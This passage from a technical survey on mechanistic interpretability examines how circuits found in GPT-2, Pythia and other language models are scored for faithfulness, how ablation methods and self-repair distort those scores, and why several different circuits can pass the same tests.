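A circuit that does no better than the empty one scores 0, and one that matches the model's average scores 1. The score can rise above 1 if a circuit omits parts such as the negative name movers, and a bad circuit can score below 0. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports 59 scores, four of them 0 or lower, for EAP circuits at 5% of the model's size, each tested on the kind of data used to find it.

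Because F compares averages, opposite errors cancel. Here are invented logit differences for four prompts:

| Prompt | Model | Circuit | Empty circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 0 |

F is 3/3 = 1, a perfect score. Yet the circuit's logit difference is 2 or 3 away from the model's on every prompt, and on the last prompt the circuit predicts the right name where the model predicts the wrong one.

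### Sufficient, necessary, complete and minimal

F measures whether a circuit is sufficient, meaning that it reproduces the behaviour alone. Researchers test whether the circuit is necessary by ablating it and running the rest of the model. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) defines a score for this test that reaches 1 when ablating the circuit has the same effect as patching every candidate part.

Neither test identifies a second mechanism that can do the same job, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's example of interchangeable parts. Wang and colleagues therefore also ask whether a circuit is complete, meaning that it behaves like the model even after the same parts have been removed from both. For every subset K of the circuit,

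|L(C without K) − L(M without K)|

should be small. Suppose the circuit is C₁, one of two identical chains of heads that can each give a logit difference of 3.5. Choosing K = C₁ leaves the circuit with 0 and the model with 3.5, which exposes the missing chain.

Testing every subset of the circuit's 26 heads isn't feasible. When Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the model, the two still behaved similarly. But when a search chose heads to remove one at a time to widen the gap between the two, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The sets it found mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't say what they had in common.

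A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary parts. Wang and colleagues counted a head as necessary if removing it changed the logit difference after some set of other heads had already been removed. Backup heads can pass this test even though they do little until the name movers are gone. All 26 heads passed, though removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

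They also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was 0.46 away. The simpler circuit is therefore better by sufficiency alone, but removing random subsets of heads or whole classes of heads showed that it was less complete than the full circuit.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, made stricter statistical versions of these tests. Their equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. Their independence test checks whether, once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the intact model's. Their minimality test adds a random path to the circuit and checks whether removing each original edge does more damage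 than removing one of the added edges.

Two circuits compiled from known programs passed all three tests. The four circuits found in trained transformers all failed the equivalence test, and the IOI and greater-than circuits also failed the other two. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and 50% of the greater-than circuit's without making them less faithful. This doesn't contradict the earlier minimality result, which concerned whole heads and allowed other heads to be removed first. Both circuits also matched the model significantly better than random circuits 90% as large as the model, so they do include important parts of it.

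### What the ablation has to do with the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied the details of the mean-ablation test on which Wang and colleagues' circuit had scored 87%. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and so did ignoring the token positions the circuit specifies. Ablating single edges instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. The median was well over 100% when both edges and positions were specified, the version of the test closest to the circuit Wang and colleagues describe. Scores were also higher when the giver's name came first in the sentence, and when the averages used for ablation came from more prompts.

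The choice of ablation method can change F enough to change one's opinion of a circuit. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured F for the same 26 heads and got 0.956 with mean ablation but 0.644 with resampling.

Miller and colleagues explain part of this with a tiny transformer compiled to compute the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. A circuit can omit this edge under resampling, which preserves the position information, but must include it under zero ablation, which destroys that information. ACDC had seemed to fail on such models when it used corrupted activations because Conmy and colleagues had compared its results with the edges needed under zero ablation. Measured against the edges needed under resampling, it recovered the circuits perfectly.

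The choice of ablation can thus change what the circuit has to do. With zero ablation, the IOI circuit must include whatever leads the model to expect a name, while with mean ablation, it only has to choose between names. A score reported without the ablation method leaves the circuit's task partly unspecified.

But choosing an ablation and reporting it doesn't make the ranking reliable. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size, made by editing reference circuits, on held-out prompts. A worse circuit could score higher than a better one under resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation alike. Some worse circuits even outscored the known mechanism while reproducing substantially less of the model's behaviour.

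### Prompts on which a good circuit fails

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the worst cases instead of the average. They measured the KL divergence between the outputs of the model and the circuit on a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, using resampling. When both prompts in a pair mentioned the same objects and places, as in the original experiments, the results were:

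| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |

Even in its worst cases, the greater-than circuit's top answers were valid years. The IOI circuit's failures were more serious. In all ten bad cases the paper lists, the model predicted the recipient but the circuit predicted the giver. In one, where Rachel gives Brandon a kiss, the model's logits were 18.4 for "Brandon" and 16.1 for "Rachel". The circuit gave "Rachel" 21.4 and no other token more than 15.5.

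When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired each clean prompt with any corrupted one, so that the object and place could change too, the IOI circuit's mean divergence rose to 5.15. They argue that this harsher test is fair because Wang and colleagues' explanation gives objects and places no role. The circuit did especially badly when the gift was a kiss or a necklace, and they suspect that parts of the model outside it become active in romantic contexts. But the data contain only eight objects, and basketballs are also among the worst cases, so romance may not be the reason. The test also used resampling, the ablation that gave this circuit the lower scores. Still, the object evidently affects an answer that was supposed to depend only on the names.

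Checking individual prompts doesn't help if the test then discards the size of the error. The equivalence test records only whether the circuit or the model did better on each prompt. The invented circuit above beats the model on two prompts and loses on two, which is the even split the test requires.

Scoring each prompt separately and averaging the scores can also mislead. In the same example, the circuit-to-model ratios of 1.4, 0.5, 0.25 and −2 average 0.04 instead of 1. When the model's own logit difference is close to zero, a small error produces an enormous ratio. Miller and colleagues found IOI prompts that scored tens of thousands of percent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) attributes such extreme values to the measure, not to a major defect in the circuit. That explanation doesn't apply to the Rachel prompt, where the circuit confidently chose a different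 name.

### Later layers make up for what is missing

Tests that remove parts have a different weakness, because later parts can compensate, as the backup name movers do. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family.

They compare a layer's direct effect, which is its direct contribution to the answer's logit, with its total effect, which is how much the logit changes when they ablate the layer and let later parts respond. On 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer should also disrupt whatever depends on it.

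After an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often added more to the top answer's logit, and late MLP blocks that normally lower that logit lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, so dropout, which Wang and colleagues suspected, can't be the general cause of this compensation.

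Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair for single heads on ordinary text in several model families, as reported in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count 0.3 as self-repair. The amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's contribution.

Part of this, possibly 30%, involves no other head or MLP block. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

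change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. More than half of the head's lost contribution seems to have been restored, although no other part of the model has changed what it does.

Another explanation is that the compensating parts were already active before the ablation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some heads oppose others in the intact model. If one head adds 1 to a logit and another subtracts 0.6 in response, removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.4 without any repair. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, observed that in ordinary runs of five model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what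 the previous one wrote. They didn't find this in GPT-2, so it can't account for the IOI backup heads.

Under any of these explanations, ablating one part at a time understates that part's role and can miss a backup entirely. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) first ranked GPT-2 small's heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model, and a documented backup head outranked another head only 60% of the time. Ranking the heads by how much that effect grew once the name movers were removed raised the figure to 94%.

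Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a whole circuit can't by itself establish the circuit's quality. When they used resampling, knocking out the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model.

### Reproducing the model's errors

GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of Zhang and colleagues' 100,000 IOI test prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would therefore agree with the model 99.1% of the time without reproducing any of its errors. Because an overall average can hide rare errors, they measured agreement separately on the prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong. To match an error, the circuit must give the same wrong answer as the model.

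| IOI circuit | Ablation | F | Right answers matched | Errors matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| | resampling | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | mean | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| | resampling | 0.887 | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | mean | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| | resampling | 0.905 | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | mean | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
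| | resampling | 1.002 | 93.7% | 17.6% |

With resampling, the Edge Pruning circuits have an almost perfect F but fail to reproduce more than four fifths of the model's errors, much like the invented circuit at the start. A coin toss between the two names would reproduce half of them, but most of these circuits reproduce fewer because they usually give the right name where the model gives the wrong one. They weren't rewarded for right answers, since all three automated methods were designed to match the model's full output probabilities.

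One possible reason is that the model's errors are close calls, which a small inaccuracy in the circuit could reverse. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired 805 of the 884 errors with right answers for which the gap between the model's two highest logits was the same to within 0.1. With mean ablation, the 26 heads matched 94.9% of the paired right answers and 14.8% of the errors. For EAP-IG, the figures were 81.9% and 42.4%, so close calls explain some, but not most, of the difference between its match rates on right answers and errors.

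Another possible reason is that the search data contain too few errors. Giving errors half the weight in ACDC's search raised the circuit's agreement with the model on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%. Searching on 500 errors and 500 right answers gave 44.2% agreement on errors and 91.4% on right answers. Errors also aren't rare in every task. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2 2B got 38% of the questions used for the search wrong. A circuit with 1% of the model's edges matched 80.3% of the model's right answers on the test questions and 54.4% of its errors.

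In some settings, a circuit matches the model's errors about as often as its right answers. In a four-layer transformer that completes Python documentation, the circuit found by EAP-IG matched 65.6% of right answers and 69.4% of errors under mean ablation, and 66.3% of both under resampling. With 14 possible answers, it could hardly have matched that many errors by chance. But when Zhang and colleagues replaced the ablated activations with constants trained to match the model's output, the two rates differed by 30 percentage points. For the circuit found by hand on this task, the gap shrank from 41 points to 8 under resampling, mainly because the circuit matched far fewer right answers.

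Pairing errors with similarly close right answers also removed several gaps on the science questions. With 2% of the edges of Llama 3.1 8B, the ARC-Challenge circuit reproduced 80.0% of all right answers but only 46.7% of the paired ones, compared with 54.9% of errors. This circuit was unreliable on close calls, whether the model was right or wrong. On the easier ARC questions, Gemma's circuits still had gaps of 15 to 21 points at several sizes.

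### Restoring the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues then looked for what Wang and colleagues' circuit had left out. They searched 3,574 combinations of a head and a type of token position, favouring additions that reproduced more of the model's errors and penalising those that lost right answers or made the circuit larger. The search added 63 combinations. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while the share of right answers it reproduced fell from 99.3% to 98.9%.

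The larger circuit matched the model's errors on 137 more prompts and its right answers on 106 fewer, so their overall agreement hardly changed. A single accuracy figure would not have shown the improvement in matching errors.

Two controls tested whether the improvement could come from adding heads of any kind or from making the circuit choose the giver more often. Random additions with the same structure matched between 17% and 41% of errors. Raising the giver's logit by a fixed amount, chosen to lose about as many right answers, matched 20%. The restored heads therefore carry information about which prompts the model gets wrong.

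In one of the 137 recovered errors, Sara and Courtney go to a hospital, Courtney gives someone a bone, and the model names Courtney as the recipient. Information about the object, "bone", changes what the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers, which then attend to the giver and copy her name. When the researchers patched only this changed signal into the original circuit, it produced the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts. When they replaced the information from the object with information from "snack", the right answer returned on 107. Holding the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed cancelled 68 of those corrections, so much of the object's influence passes through these heads.

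The other mechanism they traced starts with five heads in the first layer. These heads change the vector at the correct name, which alters the keys that the name movers use to find it. Patching those keys reproduced 35 errors. The first mechanism, like the kiss and necklace examples, shows that the object influences the choice between names. It also uses heads that were already in the circuit and lacked only the input that causes the errors.

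A circuit that makes the same mistakes as the model doesn't necessarily work the same way. For Qwen 2.5 0.5B on ARC-Challenge, adding a fitted constant to each answer letter's logit raised error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% without changing the circuit. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the test as necessary but not sufficient.

### Competence and behaviour

A circuit can therefore explain how a model is able to do a task without explaining what the model does when given the task. The 26 heads show how GPT-2 small can get from a repeated name to the right answer. But the full model's choice also depends on the object and on early processing of the correct name, and the circuit leaves much of this out. When these influences lead the model to a wrong answer, the circuit still tends to give the right one, so it usually can't show why the model made the mistake. It doesn't meet Jacovi and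 Goldberg's requirement that a faithful explanation account for errors too.

Researchers have good reason to accept the narrower aim. An explanation that included every influence on every prompt would hardly be shorter than the model's own computation. Even with 63 additions, the IOI circuit misses a quarter of the errors. But GPT-2 small makes fewer than one error in a hundred on this task, so a researcher who wants to know how it tracks names can reasonably ignore them. A narrower account can also predict some failures, such as the one Wang and colleagues caused by repeating "Mary".

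This argument holds only if the aim is stated and errors are rare. It would not justify using the circuit to diagnose failures or to guarantee how a model will behave. It is also much weaker for a task like ARC-Challenge, where Gemma 2 2B got 237 of the 586 test questions wrong, so an account of only its right answers would leave out about two fifths of its answers.

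## Is there only one circuit for a behaviour?

ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning produced IOI circuits ranging from about 260 to 6,500 edges, and each scored well on at least one common test. Either the tests accept wrong circuits or GPT-2 small has several right ones, though researchers usually speak of "the IOI circuit" as if there were only one.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would single out one value for each of its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply the idea to explanations. For a given behaviour and set of tests, an explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate passes all the tests. Two candidates are incompatible only if they explain the same behaviour in the same kind of terms, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Explanations at different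 levels of detail therefore don't count as incompatible.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Checking directly that only one candidate passes requires listing them all. This is infeasible in GPT-2 small, where 32,491 edges have 2^32,491 subsets. Méloux and colleagues therefore used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

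They began by running every possible subnetwork alone, with everything else deleted, and found 85 that made no errors. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. The only requirement was consistency, meaning that a neuron's value as a gate must follow from the values of the neurons that feed it. The same neuron can be read as different gates, depending on which activations count as a 1. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. If any activation above 0.25 counts as a 1, the neuron computes OR. If only activations above 0.75 count, it computes AND. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 altogether.

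Méloux and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction, from algorithm to network. They took two candidate algorithms for XOR, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A", which have different intermediate steps, and looked for neurons that might hold each algorithm's intermediate results. To test each match, they replaced an intermediate result in the algorithm with its value on another input, replaced the matching neurons' activations with those from that same input, and compared the outputs. 159 matches passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm, so even a test based on interventions didn't settle which algorithm the network uses.

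The counts probably overstate the number of real alternatives. The 85 circuits didn't have to be minimal, so some may be smaller circuits with unused parts added. Training a network to compute more gates at once, up to about four, also reduced the number of explanations, presumably because it left fewer parts unused. Language models perform many tasks, so they may have fewer alternative explanations for the same reason.

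But making the networks larger increased the number of circuit readings. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models might be different, but think anyone who believes so should show why.

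### Nearly disjoint circuits in GPT-2

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for different circuits for the same task in GPT-2. They trained a mask to find a circuit for the IOI task, then trained another with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, a Jaccard overlap of 0.041. After 20 such searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

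The paper also proves, under simplifying assumptions, that such rivals exist. A large model has so many subsets of edges that, if each edge adds its own term to the answer's score, some subsets with few edges in common must have nearly the same total.

Chen and colleagues conclude that all these circuits are active when the model runs normally. The evidence for that is weaker, because training a mask can build a function that the intact model doesn't use. Their smallest circuit seems to be an example. Its three edges lead from the embeddings to the first MLP block, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. On its own, this circuit chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. But head 10.7 is a negative name mover, so in the intact model it lowers the logit for "Mary". With nothing feeding its queries and keys, the head presumably attends equally to every position,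 so it lowers "John" twice and "Mary" once, which would be enough to favour "Mary".

A stricter target rules out some alternative circuits. Across Chen and colleagues' repeated runs of Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.06 when the runs rewarded only the right choice of name, and 0.34 when the circuits had to match the model's full output probabilities. The number of alternatives also seems to depend on the prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative groups of neurons are more common when a language model's output is uncertain.

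### Unstable estimates

Two searches can also return different circuits because the measurements are noisy. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. An edge's importance is its average effect over all possible prompts for the task. Researchers estimate this by averaging the edge's effect over a sample of prompts, then keep the edges whose averages are above a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.100 and two edges average 0.101 and 0.099, changing a few prompts could reverse which one they keep.

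An edge's effect varies a great deal across prompts. When the researchers patched edges exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean. With EAP's estimates, it was often larger than the mean.

They then ran EAP-IG repeatedly on three tasks (IOI, subject–verb agreement and greater-than) in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. In one test they used 100 bootstrap samples, each of which draws prompts at random from the original set, repeating some and omitting others. These are the averages:

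| What changed between runs | Jaccard overlap | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

New prompts changed the circuits less than resampling the old ones did, which is odd. Still, an overlap of 0.561 means that almost half of all the edges found by two runs on nominally the same data can appear in only one of the runs.

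Changing the settings had larger effects. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, two variants of EAP-IG found circuits with an overlap of only 0.086, though each disagreed with the model on only about a fifth of the prompts. On the other two tasks, every variant's circuit disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so low overlap between those circuits is weak evidence about whether a working circuit is unique.

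Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability, which means that several candidate explanations pass the same tests however much data there is. Instability may come partly from small samples and rough estimates, which researchers could improve. The paper's results show that EAP-IG is unstable, but not how much of the variation would remain with perfect measurements.

### Different edges, similar accuracy

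If two circuits differ, researchers can at least check whether they do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a copying task. The model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the same five words again, and then has to predict the target. Induction heads are well suited to this task, and the rule is the same whatever the words are.

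The researchers took the words from four bands, according to how often they occur in the training data, and added a control condition that samples words by their natural frequency. They ran ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts for each condition in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits:

| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
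|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and in every model above 70M the circuits for rare words were larger. But the circuits worked almost as well on the other bands, so these structural differences are weak evidence that the models copy rare words by a special mechanism. Circuits from repeated runs on one band also differed in structure but performed similarly. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three runs, yet the circuits were about as accurate on one another's prompts as on their own.

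In models above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. But in the largest model, the edges found in all five conditions kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy on their own.

A finding of "no difference" is convincing only if the method could have detected a difference. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue at the start of the prompt sets which rule applies. The model has to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a table it memorised in training. Seven of the transformers learned both rules. In six of these, removing the attention heads after the first layer broke copying but not recall from the table, and removing the MLP blocks after the first layer did the reverse.

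The method detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. A circuit for one rule was right 99.9% of the time on that rule's prompts and 57.7% of the time on the other rule's prompts, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50%. This is a good control, but the division between attention heads and MLP blocks is unusually clean, so it doesn't show that the method would detect two mechanisms that share most of their parts.

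Some of the evidence for interchangeable circuits is weaker. Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions and report that adding edges specific to one band helped other bands 81–97% as much as it helped that band. But the gain on a circuit's own band equals the whole gap between the common edges and the full circuit, yet the paper also reports that edges unique to one band contribute almost nothing. The added sets therefore probably included many edges shared by several bands, which would help all of them.

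The circuits also weren't fully interchangeable in Pythia 1.4B. Circuits for the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits for common words were only 72% accurate on rare ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, circuits again transferred well between bands, but the rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

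The way researchers test a circuit can hide all of these differences. Suppose a circuit includes one edge, from head A to head B. A strict test keeps only that edge, while a looser test keeps every connection that leaves A. When the circuit consisted of the edges common to all five conditions, Pythia 1.4B's accuracy was 12% under the strict test and 85 percentage points higher under the looser one. Tests that keep or ablate whole heads, as Wang and colleagues' did, are of the looser kind, so their scores can't establish that the particular edges in a circuit are enough to produce the behaviour.

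### Different settings, different statements

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) kept the model (GPT-2 small) and the task (IOI) fixed and varied the analyst's choices: the search objective, the ablation, the corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main experiment. One search objective failed to run, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the size threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit.

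A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might put in technical documentation. In the main version, the statement gives the part of the network that dominates the circuit (early, middle or late layers) and describes the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed. If n_c of the N specifications lead to statement c, the share of pairs that disagree is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

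If six of ten specifications give "early" and four give "late", F is 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 0.53. Mahale's F was 0.732. The most common statement, early layers and a distributed circuit, came from 41.1% of specifications. The next, late layers and a sparse circuit, came from 28.5%.

Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 edges to 10,000. Among circuits of the same size, only 27% of pairs disagreed. That is still a lot, but random circuits of equal size disagreed in 42% of pairs, so the searches did find something about the model. Size differences also help explain why the median overlap was only 4%. About a third of the circuits had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000. Even if a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one, their Jaccard overlap is only 0.1%.

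Mahale also compared what the circuits do. Two circuits agreed on average on 60% of prompts about whether the answer was right or wrong. Two circuits that are usually right will often agree by chance, so Mahale used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The circuits' kappa was 0.015, so knowing which prompts one circuit gets right hardly helps predict which ones another gets right. Mahale takes this as proof that the searches weren't just choosing among interchangeable circuits.

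Many of these circuits barely do the task, however. Accuracy was about 51% at the low end, close to chance for a choice between two names, so two such circuits would be right on different prompts just by guessing. The better evidence is that kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, including those where the circuits were about 95% accurate.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The papers seem to reach opposite conclusions, but they asked different questions:

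| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | words and samples of prompts | search objective, ablation, metric, size and other settings |
| Kept fixed | search method and settings for each model | model and task |
| Quality of circuits | at least 80% of the model's accuracy, above 70M | from about 51% to 95% accurate |
| Main test of sameness | average accuracy on other bands | right and wrong on the same prompts, corrected for chance |

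The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Repeating one reasonable procedure gives circuits with different edges but about the same accuracy, while changing the procedure gives circuits that differ in size, quality and the prompts they get right.

The low kappa among accurate circuits is harder to reconcile with a single mechanism, and Makou and colleagues' data don't rule out a similarly low kappa in their models. In models above 70M parameters, their circuits agreed about whether an answer was right in 78–93% of cases. But two circuits that are each 88% accurate and make unrelated errors would agree in 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%, of cases. At 96% accuracy, they would agree in 92%. The reported agreement is close to what chance would produce. Perhaps the accurate circuits in both studies contain enough to handle a typical prompt but each fail on different prompts. This would fit the finding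 that IOI circuits reproduce GPT-2 small's right answers much better than its errors.

Makou and colleagues separate three possible reasons why circuits differ. The search may be noisy, several small subgraphs may each reproduce the behaviour when run alone, or the model may use several mechanisms in parallel. They regard their results as direct evidence for noise and for multiple subgraphs, but not for parallel mechanisms. Establishing those would require ablating several circuits together in the intact model.

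### What an auditor loses

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems will have to document "the general logic of the AI system". Mahale proposes a test for any such statement that rests on a circuit. The provider lists every specification that a competent analyst could defend, and the statement passes if a large enough share of them lead to it. The loosest tolerance Mahale considered requires a share of 80%. The most common statement about GPT-2 small reached 41%, and a much vaguer one, with only two possible versions, reached 73%. Fixing the evaluation metric, the most influential single choice, still left 59% of pairs in disagreement.

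Mahale's test is not part of the Act, and its result depends on which specifications count as defensible. A regulator could reasonably exclude circuits that perform no better than guessing, which might raise the share. The test also used only GPT-2 small on one task, which is far from any system a regulator would want to audit. Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia 160M but had not yet run it.

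This problem doesn't depend on the exact threshold. Suppose a bank has to explain how a model assesses loan applications. If several circuits pass the usual tests, the bank could submit one that happens to leave out the heads that respond to an applicant's postcode. An auditor couldn't detect the omission from that circuit alone, because a circuit that works without a piece of information doesn't show that the full model ignores it.

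The existence of several circuits matters much less to someone who needs only one working account. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts a model's behaviour or helps people control it. Gao and colleagues used their account of how a model counts nested brackets to predict, correctly, that long lists would cause mistakes. That prediction would be just as useful if another circuit had also passed the tests.

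Méloux and colleagues cite classical mechanics as a precedent, since it has two formulations that posit different underlying entities but give the same predictions. Different circuits for a behaviour usually don't give the same predictions. If one circuit includes a head that another omits, they suggest different results from ablating that head in the intact model, so further experiments can often rule one of them out. An engineer who wants to remove a behaviour also needs to know about more than one circuit, because any other mechanism that produces the behaviour must be removed too.

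### Making circuits more repeatable

The simplest remedy is to repeat the search and report how much the circuits vary. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. EAP-IG's average of 0.561 is below this threshold. Using coarser units can also make circuits more consistent, but Li and Subramani found that circuits of whole heads and MLP blocks share most of their parts even across different tasks.

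Makou and colleagues recommend running a search at least three times and keeping the edges that most runs select. There is some reason to expect the runs to share a stable core. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) found that graphs of learned features in Gemma 2 2B differed at the periphery but had a core in common. But majority voting works badly when parts are interchangeable. If three routes do the same job and each run picks one at random, each route gets about a third of the votes and the final circuit contains none of them. Voting also can't separate prompts that the model handles in different ways. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, standard methods average over all the prompts and return one circuit even when the prompts differ in this way.

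Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn voting into a mathematical guarantee. Their method can use any search algorithm:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset with probability p, and run the search on what remains.
2. Repeat this many times (they use 1,000) and record how often the search selects each edge.
3. Include an edge if its estimated chance of selection is above a threshold τ, and exclude it if its chance of being left out is above τ. Otherwise, abstain, which in practice leaves the edge out of the circuit.

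The guarantee covers up to r changes to the original dataset, where a change means adding, removing or replacing a prompt:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

If someone changes r prompts, the random deletions remove all of them with probability at least pʳ, and the search then receives the same data as before. The changes can therefore lower an edge's chance of selection by at most 1 − pʳ. An edge that starts above τ stays above one half as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least 0.5, and solving this for r gives the formula. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the guarantee covers one change. Covering 59 changes with the same τ requires p = 0.99, so each search would use only about 1% of the prompts.

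Anani and colleagues state that an edge's verdict will not change within this limit, which is slightly too strong. Suppose a search always selects an edge unless one particular prompt is present. Adding that prompt lowers the edge's chance of selection from 1 to 0.6 when p = 0.6. The search still selects the edge more often than not, but 0.6 is below τ = 0.95, so the method would now abstain.

On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, both ordinary EAP-IG and the certified version reached 100% accuracy, but the certified circuit had 12.9% of the edges instead of 30%. On the greater-than task, it had 1% instead of 4%. On IOI prompts unlike those used in the search, accuracy rose from 99% to 100%. Anani and colleagues tuned p and τ for each language task and reported the best setting, which favours their method somewhat. The certified IOI circuit is also still large, with around 4,000 edges.

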